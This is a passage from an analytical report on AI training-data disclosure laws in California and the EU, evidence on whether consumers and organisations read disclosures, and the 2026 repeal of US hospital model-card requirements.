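The two sides disagree about how much a "high-level summary" must contain. Requiring developers to name their sources and explain how they selected them might inform buyers, but it would also inform competitors. The brief stresses how little the law demands. If a statement like OpenAI's is enough, the law poses little threat to xAI's trade secrets, but California has trouble showing that buyers benefit.

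Complying has not been difficult so far. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements without suing, and Johnston found that xAI had also posted a similarly vague one. Sokhansanj thinks the case matters mainly because companies could use the same arguments against later transparency laws.

### What the bank would need to know

Shen and colleagues work out the minimum disclosure needed for each purpose of a data transparency law. The table applies their analysis to the bank.

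| The bank's question | What would answer it | Do AB 2013 or the EU summary require it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this publisher's books? | A yes-or-no answer for each work | No | Only with access to the data |
| Did the developer license its data? | A description of its licences | In general terms | Hardly; regulators may depend on complaints |
| Did it use personal data? | A description of the data | Yes | Not thoroughly |
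| Do the data represent the bank's customers? | A large random sample, or all the data | No | Yes, with the sample |
| Did the model see the test questions in training? | A description of data processing, or answers for each question | Not explicitly | Partly, from the model's behaviour |

**Copyright.** A statement that the data "may include" protected works applies to nearly every large model, so it does not help the bank choose one. Answers about individual works would be more informative, but an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers that they shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025). Even a complete list of works would not settle the bank's risk while the law on training with copyrighted works is uncertain. A promise from the developer to cover copyright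 claims would protect the bank more directly.

In principle, a simple description of personal data is enough, because the bank could choose between a developer that used it and one that did not. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say that their training data contain or may contain personal data. Shen and colleagues describe this as part of an "impact gap". They say disclosure changes developers' behaviour only if readers understand it, have alternatives to choose from, and put enough pressure on developers to improve. If every capable model was trained on most of the web, the bank has no alternative.

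No existing rule requires developers to disclose a sample of their training data, but the bank may not need one to judge whether a model suits its customers. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. A developer can compensate for unrepresentative data by giving more weight to the few examples from a small group, or by correcting the model after training. The bank would learn more from error rates for the kinds of customers it serves than from any description of the data.

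### The EU's standard form

Developers of general-purpose models owe a public summary of training content under EU law too, but here they must use a fixed form. European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls it a "common minimal baseline". The form has three parts:

- **General information:** the model, its release date, the types of data, and the amount of each type within broad bands.
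- **Sources:** public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
- **Processing:** how the developer respects copyright holders' refusals and removes illegal content.

According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, developers must also list the websites that supplied the most data.

Large developers were slow to comply with the EU duty to publish a summary of training data, which took effect for new models in August 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the EU on 23 April 2026, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI and Google had published on time in California,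 where a vague page was enough, even though the possible penalties there were far smaller.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a method for grading the EU summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin applies it. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published theirs.

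The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries, once for transparency and once for usefulness. The usefulness grades vary widely:

| Usefulness grade | Summaries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 11 | Pleias, Apertus, Bria, Adobe Firefly |
| C | 26 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3, xAI's Grok 4.5 |
| D or F | 27 | All six from OpenAI, all eight from Anthropic, all three from Meta |

The lab cares mainly about whether people can enforce their rights, so a summary with a low grade may still be useful to a buyer. But some developers gave far more detail than others in response to the same form. Most of the best summaries come from smaller developers, many of them European. Adobe and Bria advertise their image models as trained on licensed content, so they gain by describing their sources, as the unraveling argument predicts.

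Many of the weaker summaries do not directly answer the most useful questions. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) identifies them only by categories such as "legal and government resources". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also lists kinds of site and adds that they include "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which cover most of the web.

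Most developers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but don't say which of its dated versions they used, so nobody can look up which pages they trained on. Some, including Mistral, did not identify their own web crawlers in August, which makes it hard for website owners to block those crawlers. The lab reports, citing the news outlet Euractiv, that the European Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish training data summaries.

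### Fixed questions and free text

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written about their training data under both laws, which allows a comparison within the same company.

| | OpenAI, California | OpenAI, EU (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic, California | Anthropic, EU (Claude Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | "Trillions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens | "Billions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens |
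| Named public dataset | None | Common Crawl | None | Common Crawl |
| Web crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot | "General-purpose" crawler | ClaudeBot |
| Collection period | From about 2018 | March 2013 to May 2026 (web crawling) | Varies by model | March 2024 to July 2026 (web crawling) |
| Websites | None named | Kinds of site | None named | Kinds of site |

Both companies were more specific on the EU form than in their California statements when it asked for a name, a date or a choice between ranges. Their descriptions, such as those of websites, were much the same in both. Anthropic answered the form's catch-all question about other sources by writing that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts". Its California statement did not mention these, according to Johnston, although Anthropic had hired someone in 2024 to buy and scan books on a large scale.

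A yes-or-no question doesn't always get a clear answer. Anthropic answered yes when asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders. OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" and described "broad partnerships" that "may include" access to unpublished content.

The comparison suggests that a fixed form makes disclosures more specific, but the fines could explain some or all of the difference. Each EU summary also covers only one model, which makes dates and amounts easier to state.

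Even so, many of the added details do not help the bank choose. Both companies ticked the highest band for text and named Common Crawl. The middle band, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, is too wide to distinguish most smaller models. But OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra on audio and video, while Anthropic marks both as not applicable for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic used people's interactions with the model itself, subject to their settings, while OpenAI reports using only interactions with its other products. This last difference could matter to a bank whose staff will type in borrowers' details, although the bank would learn more from its contract about how the developer may use them.

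The forms help even less with choosing between two models from the same developer. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are nearly identical apart from the model names, the dates and the list of models that generated synthetic data. The dates might lead a firm that needs recent tax law to prefer the newer model, because OpenAI collected some data for GPT-5.5 up to February 2026 and some for GPT-6 Astra up to 6 August. But the summary does not show how much of the data is recent.

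Researchers can also impose a common set of questions without a law. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, using public material and reports that developers submit. Shen and colleagues count ten indicators about data in the index's original design, on matters such as the data's size, composition and processing, and whether they include copyrighted, proprietary or personal material. A buyer can use the index to compare how much developers reveal, but the score does not measure the quality of their data. Shen and colleagues also say it is unclear which practical goal each indicator serves.

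A low transparency score can also mean that the scorer missed documents in which the developer disclosed more. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) used a language model to score how much the documents for 26 code-writing models reveal about 20 ethical aspects of their development, such as licensing, privacy and working conditions. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 based on the model cards alone, and 2.82 after following their references to technical papers and other documents. Some of those references led to documents about a different version of the model. Even with all the documents, 58 to 85 per cent of the models had no evidence on aspects such as fair wages and working conditions.

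## Who reads disclosures: the public and professional buyers

A specific disclosure helps buyers only if they read it or someone reads it for them. Most of the evidence on whether people read disclosures comes from consumers, who accept privacy policies and software licences far more often than banks buy loan software.

### The time it would take

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The policies of the 75 most popular websites ran from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for people with a high school education, the median policy takes 10 minutes to read. They estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading every policy would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day,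 at a time when Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online.

Even skimming is slow. In an online test, participants typically needed 6.3 minutes to find the company's street address in a policy. At that rate, skimming every policy would take 154 hours a year.

McDonald and Cranor valued an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it. At those rates, reading every privacy policy would cost each user $3,534 a year and the United States $781 billion, while all online advertising in the country brought in about $21 billion in 2007. These figures are rough because the yearly number of sites is extrapolated from monthly data and sites with the same owner may share a policy. They also leave out the time a careful shopper would need to compare rival sites. Tkacik (2017) reports in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* that Cranor, who studies these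 policies for a living, does not spend 244 hours a year reading them.

### How many people open a licence

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) studied shoppers' behaviour using the browsing records of a panel of US households that had agreed to let a research company log every web page they opened. It tracked 45,091 households' visits to the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. All the companies posted their licences online, and none made customers accept the licence at checkout, so anyone who opened one did so by choice.

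Many visitors to a software company's website have no plan to buy anything, so Bakos and colleagues tried several definitions of a shopper. People opened the licence in 55 of the 120,545 visits (0.05 per cent) in which they viewed at least two pages of a software retailer's site. Of the 3,534 people who began to check out at some point in the month, 6 (0.17 per cent) opened it. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, enough to read about 120 words of a text that averaged 2,277.

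Shoppers could have learned about the terms elsewhere, so the researchers also checked visits to 25 popular review, technology and consumer sites. Only three of 148,552 shopping sessions led to a page with information about licences. The version of the study published in 2014 covers 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, and again finds that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers open the licence. Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the text, since finding it online takes almost no effort.

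Other settings produce higher figures. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) is a literature review for the British government on how to present online terms. Its accompanying technical report gives opening rates for terms and privacy policies from under 1 per cent to roughly 20 per cent. People probably also overstate how much they read. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey of 147 students in which 60 per cent said they read or skimmed parts of a standard contract before agreeing to it.

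The few people who do read disclosures seem to choose sensibly which ones to read. Shoppers in the browsing study were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had less reputation to rely on.

### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

Low reading rates would matter less if the people who do read disclosures protected everyone else. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*. A company that sells to thousands of people usually cannot tell careful shoppers from the rest, and writing separate contracts for them would be too expensive. If enough customers are careful, the company has to offer everyone the terms that will win this "informed minority."

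Schwartz and Wilde's main example is about price. A clothes dryer costs a shop $200 to supply and sells for $400, which leaves just enough to cover the shop's fixed costs, but customers would pay up to $500. A shop that raised its price to $500 would make $300 per sale instead of $200 but lose every customer who compared prices, so it would lose money if more than a third of customers did. Surveys from the time found that at least 35 per cent of people who bought major appliances visited two or more shops, so Schwartz and Wilde thought such a market could well be competitive.

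The same reasoning applies to contract terms. Suppose a company makes a profit of m on each sale with good terms and could save a further k per sale by offering worse ones. A share r of customers read the terms and refuse to buy if they are bad, while the rest buy regardless. Per potential customer, good terms earn the company m and bad terms earn it (1 − r)(m + k). Good terms therefore pay when:

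r > k ÷ (m + k)

If m is 20 and k is 5, the company offers good terms only if more than 20 per cent of customers read.

Bakos and colleagues reached the same figure for real software, using technical support as their example of a good term because it is one of the most valuable promises in a licence. Companies that sold support separately charged an average of 25 to 30 per cent of the product's price for a year of it, so the researchers estimated that providing it cost about 20 per cent of the price. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a $25 program with a year's support leaves a profit of about $20, and dropping the support saves $5. The company would therefore keep the support only if at least 20 per cent of customers read the licence, about 200 times the share who opened it. If only one customer in 1,000 reads the licence, the company would keep a good term only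 if it cost less than 2.5 cents per sale.

Some readers also buy whatever the terms are, so more customers have to read. If only half of readers reject bad terms, 40 per cent of customers have to read. Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that software shoppers who read the licence were just as likely to buy when its terms were more one-sided. If that holds generally, no number of readers would be enough.

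Schwartz and Wilde noted that terms are harder to evaluate than prices, so some people who compare prices will ignore the terms. They suggested that even where prices are competitive, officials should be suspicious of an obscurely worded term if more than about a third of the people who compare prices ignore terms.

The browsing data rule out an informed minority in this market, but they do not prove that the licences were bad, because companies also worry about their reputations. In an earlier study of 647 software licences, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all favoured the seller more than the law's default rules do, but that many still gave buyers more than the legal minimum.

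### When a simpler presentation works

When few people read disclosures, lawmakers often ask for shorter and clearer documents. The Behavioural Insights Team lists summary tables, icons, shorter text and explanations at the moment of decision among the techniques that look promising for helping people understand. Two experiments on privacy led to very different conclusions about whether this kind of help changes what people do.

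In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2007), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues had people in Pittsburgh use their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, each costing about $15, from real online shops. Participants received $45 and kept what they did not spend, so they had a reason to look for low prices. They shopped through a search engine that listed the cheapest shop first, and shops with better privacy charged a little more.

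One group saw a privacy rating of up to four green boxes beside many of the shops and could open a short summary of each rated shop's privacy policy. A second group saw the same boxes but was told that they measured accessibility for people with poor sight, which hardly any shoppers consider when they buy. A third group saw no boxes. In the published results, given in INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), the privacy group made 47.4 per cent of its battery purchases from the shop with the highest rating, compared with 5.6 per cent in the group without boxes. For the sex toy, the figures were 33.3 per cent and zero. People in the privacy group paid about 60 cents more per item. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so shoppers were responding to what the boxes meant.

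Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested clearer wording instead. Their survey asked people about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop medical treatments. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, written with all, some or none of the recommended techniques, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font. A control group saw a blank screen. The policy was alarming because it let the researchers sell the data and give it to insurance companies. Simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood, expected or were willing to reveal. Respondents were pleased with the policy, including those who had seen only the blank screen.

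| | Tsai and colleagues | Ben-Shahar and Chilton |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | A rating beside the seller's name, with a policy summary they could open | A policy they had to read |
| Alternatives | Other shops with the same product | None |
| Cost of protecting their privacy | About 60 cents | Leaving questions unanswered |
| Effect | Many chose a more private shop | Little or none |

The most likely explanation is that the ratings helped people choose between sellers. A shopper could see at a glance which shop was better and switch to it for less than a dollar. Survey respondents had no other survey to choose, so even a perfect understanding of the policy was of little use, and they had little reason to study it. Shoppers could also use the ratings without reading a policy, while respondents had to read even the clearest policy themselves. Making a text more prominent provides neither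 advantage, as Marotta-Wurgler found that people hardly read licences more often when they were more prominent.

The participants also differed, because Tsai and colleagues screened out the 12.5 per cent of volunteers who were least worried about privacy. Their experiment had only 48 complete responses, and they gave participants a sheet that explained the boxes. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary shop. No group in Pittsburgh saw the policy summaries without the ratings, and no group in the survey could choose a rival, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the ratings and how much from having a choice.

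Clearer wording can fail to change what people think they have agreed to, even when they pay attention. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago Law School, Strahilevitz and Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from Facebook's policy on facial recognition and Google's on scanning emails. Some read old, vague versions and others explicit ones. Participants seem to have read closely, yet both groups were equally likely to think they had authorised the practices, including ones they found highly intrusive. They apparently relied on what they already believed companies were allowed to do.

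### Ratings, seals and app labels

A short label can also be wrong, and buyers who rely on it will not read the document that would correct it. The ratings in Tsai and colleagues' experiment came from policies that the shops had published in a machine-readable format called P3P. The software could check whether a policy matched a user's preferences, but not whether the shop obeyed it. A shop without such a policy got no rating. Popular web browsers supported P3P, but McDonald and Cranor report that most people never became familiar with it.

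Certification does not necessarily solve the problem. TRUSTe certified website privacy policies and sold sites a seal to display. McDonald and Cranor cite a study which found that sites with the seal typically had less protective policies than sites without it. Shoppers who trusted the seal would therefore have tended to choose sites with weaker privacy policies.

App stores have brought privacy labels to a much larger public. Apple has required them since December 2020 and Google since 2022. The labels list the types of data an app collects and what the developer does with them, and are much quicker to read than a privacy policy. But developers fill in the labels themselves, so a careless or dishonest developer can end up with a better-looking label than an honest one. The stores also show the labels on each app's page instead of beside the apps in search results. Someone who wants the more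 private of two apps has to open both pages and compare the lists, without a rating like the one that influenced purchases in Pittsburgh.

### The case against mandated disclosure

*More Than You Wanted to Know*, a 2014 book by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, claims that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should mostly stop relying on it. Ben-Shahar knew that readers might distrust the survey experiment because it agreed with his book, so he and Chilton circulated their paper to colleagues before collecting the data.

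According to the book, many people dislike making complicated decisions and prefer advice to data. Each disclosure is too long for them, and there would be too many even if each were short. By McDonald and Cranor's figures, cutting each policy to one minute would still leave 24 hours of reading a year for privacy alone. In the book's view, simplification does not help much, because a simple account of a complicated subject has to leave out something important. Lawmakers nevertheless keep adding mandates, because these mandates look helpful, cost the government little and offend few people. In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) advised members worried about data collection to look for remedies other than disclosure and transparency.

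A disclosure can work even if buyers don't read it. In the 2000s, US companies generally did not have to post privacy policies, but the Federal Trade Commission could take action against those that posted one and broke its promises. Disclosure can also lead a company to improve its product before anyone complains. *A Bad Education*, a law article by Jane Bambauer and two colleagues, criticizes American privacy disclosures, but says in its abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Bambauer et al. Article on Defects in Privacy Disclosures*, that disclosure mandates at their best help consumers weigh costs and benefits and "inspire firms to reduce unnecessary risks".

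The alternatives also have drawbacks. Schwartz and Wilde point out that when the state sets the terms of a contract, it imposes one set of preferences on customers who may want different things. Some would rather have a lower price than a longer warranty, for example. Banning a harmful practice avoids this problem if nobody would knowingly accept the practice, but few facts about AI training data are so clear-cut.

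The critique is most convincing when applied to long texts that individuals encounter every day while making small decisions. The Pittsburgh shoppers are a counterexample to its strongest form, because they used a disclosure once somebody had turned it into a ranking. We also can't infer much from the evidence about consumers to a bank, which may pay a team to evaluate a single purchase.

### Whether organisations read better

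Organisations have more reason to read disclosures because a fact is worth more in a larger purchase but takes no longer to read. In the loan-software example, an outside laboratory's finding raised the bank's expected value from 88 to 92 units. If each unit is $10,000, the finding is worth $40,000, far more than the $2,000 of analyst time needed to read it. For a small credit union where each unit is $300, the same finding is worth $1,200, which is less than the analyst's time, so the credit union does better not to read it.

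Schwartz and Wilde thought that officials could worry less about business markets because many firms employ specialists to shop for them. Hope and colleagues' study of company risk warnings offers some support for this, as it found that Morgan Stanley analysts judged the uncertainty of their forecasts better when a company's warnings were specific. But analysts spend their careers on a few companies, while a purchasing department may deal with hundreds of unfamiliar vendors.

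Large buyers usually send a vendor a security questionnaire rather than wait for its public documents. The questions may cover how the vendor encrypts data, who has access and whether it has had a breach. Industry bodies such as the Cloud Security Alliance publish standard versions, so a vendor can answer once for many customers. Security, legal and purchasing staff may each review the answers before the buyer signs. US bank regulators expect banks to investigate important vendors before signing a contract. For an AI product, buyers can add questions about training data, testing and human oversight.

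A questionnaire lets the buyer choose the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic were more specific when answering the EU form's requests for names and dates than in their free-form California statements, and a bank can ask its vendors for similar detail. But the answers still come from the seller. Nearly any vendor can answer yes to "Do you test for bias?", so the answer is boilerplate. The bank would learn more by asking for the error rate among borrowers under 25, the number of borrowers in the test and a copy of the results.

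There is much less evidence on how carefully organisations read suppliers' replies to their questionnaires than on whether consumers open licences. A completed questionnaire shows only that someone asked the questions. Staff may file it to show an auditor that they followed the procedure, particularly if the department that wants the software has already chosen it. The person who reads the answers may also not use the product. In hospitals, for example, the clinicians who use the software may not be the people who read its model cards.

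### Why a large reader may not protect small ones

In business markets, a single customer can be the informed minority. The vendor cares about the share of its sales that comes from buyers who read disclosures, so one bank that reads them carefully and accounts for a quarter of sales exceeds the 20 per cent threshold on its own.

However, Schwartz and Wilde's argument assumes that the seller offers everyone the same terms, and large customers often negotiate their own. Suppose a vendor sells 100 licences, 25 to the careful bank and 75 to small lenders that do not read disclosures. As before, the vendor earns 20 per licence with good terms and 25 with bad ones.

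| The vendor's offer | Profit |
|---|---|
| Good terms for everyone | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |
| Bad terms for everyone, so the bank leaves | 75 × 25 = 1,875 |
| Good terms for the bank, bad terms for the rest | 25 × 20 + 75 × 25 = 2,375 |

The bank's scrutiny of the terms protects the small lenders only if the vendor has to treat all its customers alike. Otherwise the vendor can write the bank a separate contract, which may include a right to audit the vendor, a promise to cover legal claims or an early warning of faults. The standard contract includes none of these, so the small lenders are no better off than if nobody had read the terms.

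Small buyers benefit more when the bank complains about the software itself. If the bank discovers that the model misjudges young borrowers, the vendor may find it cheaper to correct the model for everyone than to maintain two versions. A credit union then gets the better model without reading the disclosure. It gains nothing if the vendor corrects only the bank's copy or promises compensation for errors only to the bank.

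### AI tools that read for the buyer

Software that reads disclosures for people already existed when Bakos and colleagues collected their data. A free program called EULAlyzer analysed software licences. Only three shopping sessions led to licence information, and two of them involved people who downloaded EULAlyzer. The program therefore did little to raise reading rates while shoppers had to look for it themselves.

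Current language models are much more capable than P3P tools, which could use only policies that companies had coded in a special format. A language model can read ordinary prose, and researchers have already used one to classify the AI warnings in British annual reports. A small lender could have a model compare the documents of ten vendors, find what has changed since last year and list the questions each vendor has left unanswered. If the cost of reading fell from $2,000 to $20, the credit union in the earlier example would gain by reading.

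Browsers or purchasing software that checked terms automatically could also restore the informed minority, perhaps raising the share of readers from one in 1,000 to more than one in five. Buyers would still have to act on the warnings and have another seller to turn to. A tool that compared sellers when buyers were choosing would resemble the ratings in Pittsburgh, while one that only summarised a single policy would be closer to the simplified notices that had little effect.

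An AI tool cannot extract a fact that the seller left out. If good and bad vendors would publish the same text, neither the text nor a summary based only on it helps a buyer tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is 1). For example, a tool could not determine from OpenAI's and Anthropic's California statements whether either company's data actually included aggregate consumer information. It could flag the missing answer, and the bank could then ask the vendor for it. A small lender could ask the same question, but the vendor has less reason to answer because losing a small customer would matter less.

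## Mandatory model cards for hospital software, 2025 to 2026

A hospital has more reason than a shopper to read about software before using it, because one faulty tool can affect thousands of patients. In January 2025 the US government began to require makers of hospital record software to give users a detailed model card for each predictive tool they supplied. In October 2026 it repealed the requirement, effective 28 December. It argued mainly that clinicians did not use the cards and that producing them burdened developers.

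### What the cards covered

Hospital record software generates many automatic prompts. Some, such as warnings about drug interactions, follow rules that people wrote. Others come from predictive tools, which learn patterns from the records of past patients. Such a tool might score the risk that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

HTI-1, the 2024 rule that created the cards, broadly defined the tools they describe. These include any technology that supports decisions with predictions, classifications, recommendations, evaluations or analyses derived from training data, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* lists alerts, dashboards, patient lists and reminder messages among the forms they can take.

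The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, imposed the duty through its standards for certified record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review. Developers of certified software that chose to offer predictive tools had to describe each tool in plain language by giving 31 facts, called source attributes, which fall into nine groups.

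| Group | Number of facts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it predicts |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable settings, known risks and limits |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the data cover, whether race or age is an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias |
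| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, and where |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often the developer checks the tool, results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool |

A developer's answers about fairness or monitoring could easily be boilerplate. The performance figures and the account of outside testing are harder to copy, and a hospital needs them together with the facts about patients. Suppose a sepsis tool catches 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have sepsis, 47 per cent of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where 2 per cent do, only 14 per cent of the same tool's alerts are correct, and staff might soon start to ignore them.

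HTI-1 mostly required developers to report on their tools, not to test them. A developer that had never validated its tool on outside patients could comply by marking the results as unavailable, so a hospital could at least tell that this validation was missing.

Tools from other sources were a bigger gap. Hospitals can add predictive tools from outside developers or medical publishers to their record software, or build their own. The software had to include fields for these parties to enter source attributes, but certified developers had to fill them in only for tools they supplied. ONC also decided against requiring the software to flag when another party's attributes were unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A hospital that found no attributes for such a tool could learn little from their absence, much like a job seeker in New York who finds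 no bias audit on an employer's website.

Users found the cards inside the record software. HIMSS, an association for health technology professionals, notes in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) that the software had to let a limited group of users write or revise the attributes, and that developers had to disclose their risk management publicly. HTI-1 did not require developers to publish the cards themselves. A hospital could therefore consult a card before switching on a tool in software it already had, but a hospital choosing between two record systems would have had to ask each vendor for its cards.

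### The case for repeal

The agency, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed the repeal in December 2025. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) cites a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI, which told agencies to review their actions under an earlier order on AI safety. The agency acknowledged that it had proposed the cards more than six months before the earlier order, but considered the aims of the cards and the order similar. It also argued that nobody seemed to use the cards, that the expected benefits had not appeared, and that the requirement treated competitors unequally and held back innovation.

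Its claim about use relies on a letter from the EHR Association, whose members make health record software and had to produce the cards. The association wrote on 16 April 2025, three and a half months after the mandate took effect, that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. It may well have been right about clinicians. A nurse answering a sepsis alert has to attend to the patient, and even people with time to spare seldom open privacy policies or software licences.

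The agency knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at or edited a source attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals decide whether to adopt a tool.

The lack of published proof that the cards change decisions is only weak evidence that they don't, because hospitals rarely publish their reasons for choosing software. Suppose that if the cards were changing decisions, there would be a 10 per cent chance of somebody publishing proof within the first year. The lack of proof then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. A reader who initially gave the cards an even chance of working would lower that to 47 per cent.

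The agency did not report how often users opened the cards, although it cited usage figures elsewhere in the same proposal. To justify dropping a requirement for software that reconciles patients' medication lists, it noted that customers of Epic, a large maker of record software, had reconciled 66 million medications. It reasoned that vendors would keep such a popular function without a mandate. That argument does not apply to model cards, because a vendor with a weak tool gains by dropping its card.

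In 2024 the agency had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate tools, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. Less than 12 months after the cards appeared, it judged that the savings were not materialising. That judgment also came early, since a hospital that had picked its sepsis tool in 2024 might not have reconsidered it by then.

Health record software companies had a stronger complaint, which was that technology companies selling similar tools without certification did not have to provide model cards. ASTP/ONC admitted that it lacked the authority to require them to. A hospital might therefore reject a tool whose developer disclosed a fault and buy a worse one whose developer disclosed nothing. A sceptical buyer would treat a missing card as a warning, but many participants in the disclosure experiments were not sceptical enough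 when information was withheld.

### What the final rule changed

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date and the risk management requirements for predictive tools.

The agency retreated on many of its other proposals. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it still repealed the requirement for the cards, even though a large majority of the public comments on that proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about medical AI. By that account, ONC acknowledged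 that transparency has value but argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic objects that many predictive tools in record software fall outside the FDA's device reviews.

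ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) predicts that lower barriers to certification will bring in competitors and give hospitals more choice. More choice helps a hospital less if it cannot tell the products apart. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the agency had adopted some of its recommendations, but it did not mention the model cards.

The published savings estimates cover the whole rule, so they do not show what the cards alone cost. The headline figure of $1.55 billion is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7 per cent. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that developers would save an average of 4,000 hours each in the first year, but that estimate was for the rule as first proposed, including removals that the agency later dropped.

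### The readers the government left out

Some comments, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, argued that the people who needed the cards were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, and that the agency had looked for the wrong readers. These teams decide whether a tool goes live and later check whether it does what the vendor promised.

If that is right, we should expect only a small share of users to open the cards, even when the cards work well. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clinicians and a five-person AI committee. The committee reads the card for a new sepsis tool, sees that the developer tested it only on intensive care patients, and keeps it off the general wards. Only 0.5 per cent of the hospital's users open the card, but it affects the care of every patient on those wards.

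The California Department of Justice (2026) made the most detailed objection, in a letter signed by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The letter drew on an inquiry the office began in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial bias in the software they buy. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how vendors had built their models, because vendors treated this as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

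The letter shows that hospitals lacked the kind of information the cards contained. But the inquiry began more than two years before the cards existed, and the letter cites no hospital that used a card to reject a tool. California argued that if providers had trouble using the cards, the agency should improve them rather than abolish them.

Its examples of biased tools suggest that a card could have revealed some problems but not others. In 2019 researchers found that an algorithm for choosing patients for extra care favoured white patients. It used the cost of past care as a measure of medical need, but black patients tended to have lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. A card that stated what the tool predicted would have given a careful reader a chance to notice the problem. The University of California San Francisco used an algorithm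 to predict which patients would miss appointments, so that it could double-book their slots. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. Part of the harm came from how the clinic used the predictions, which a card showing their accuracy would not have revealed.

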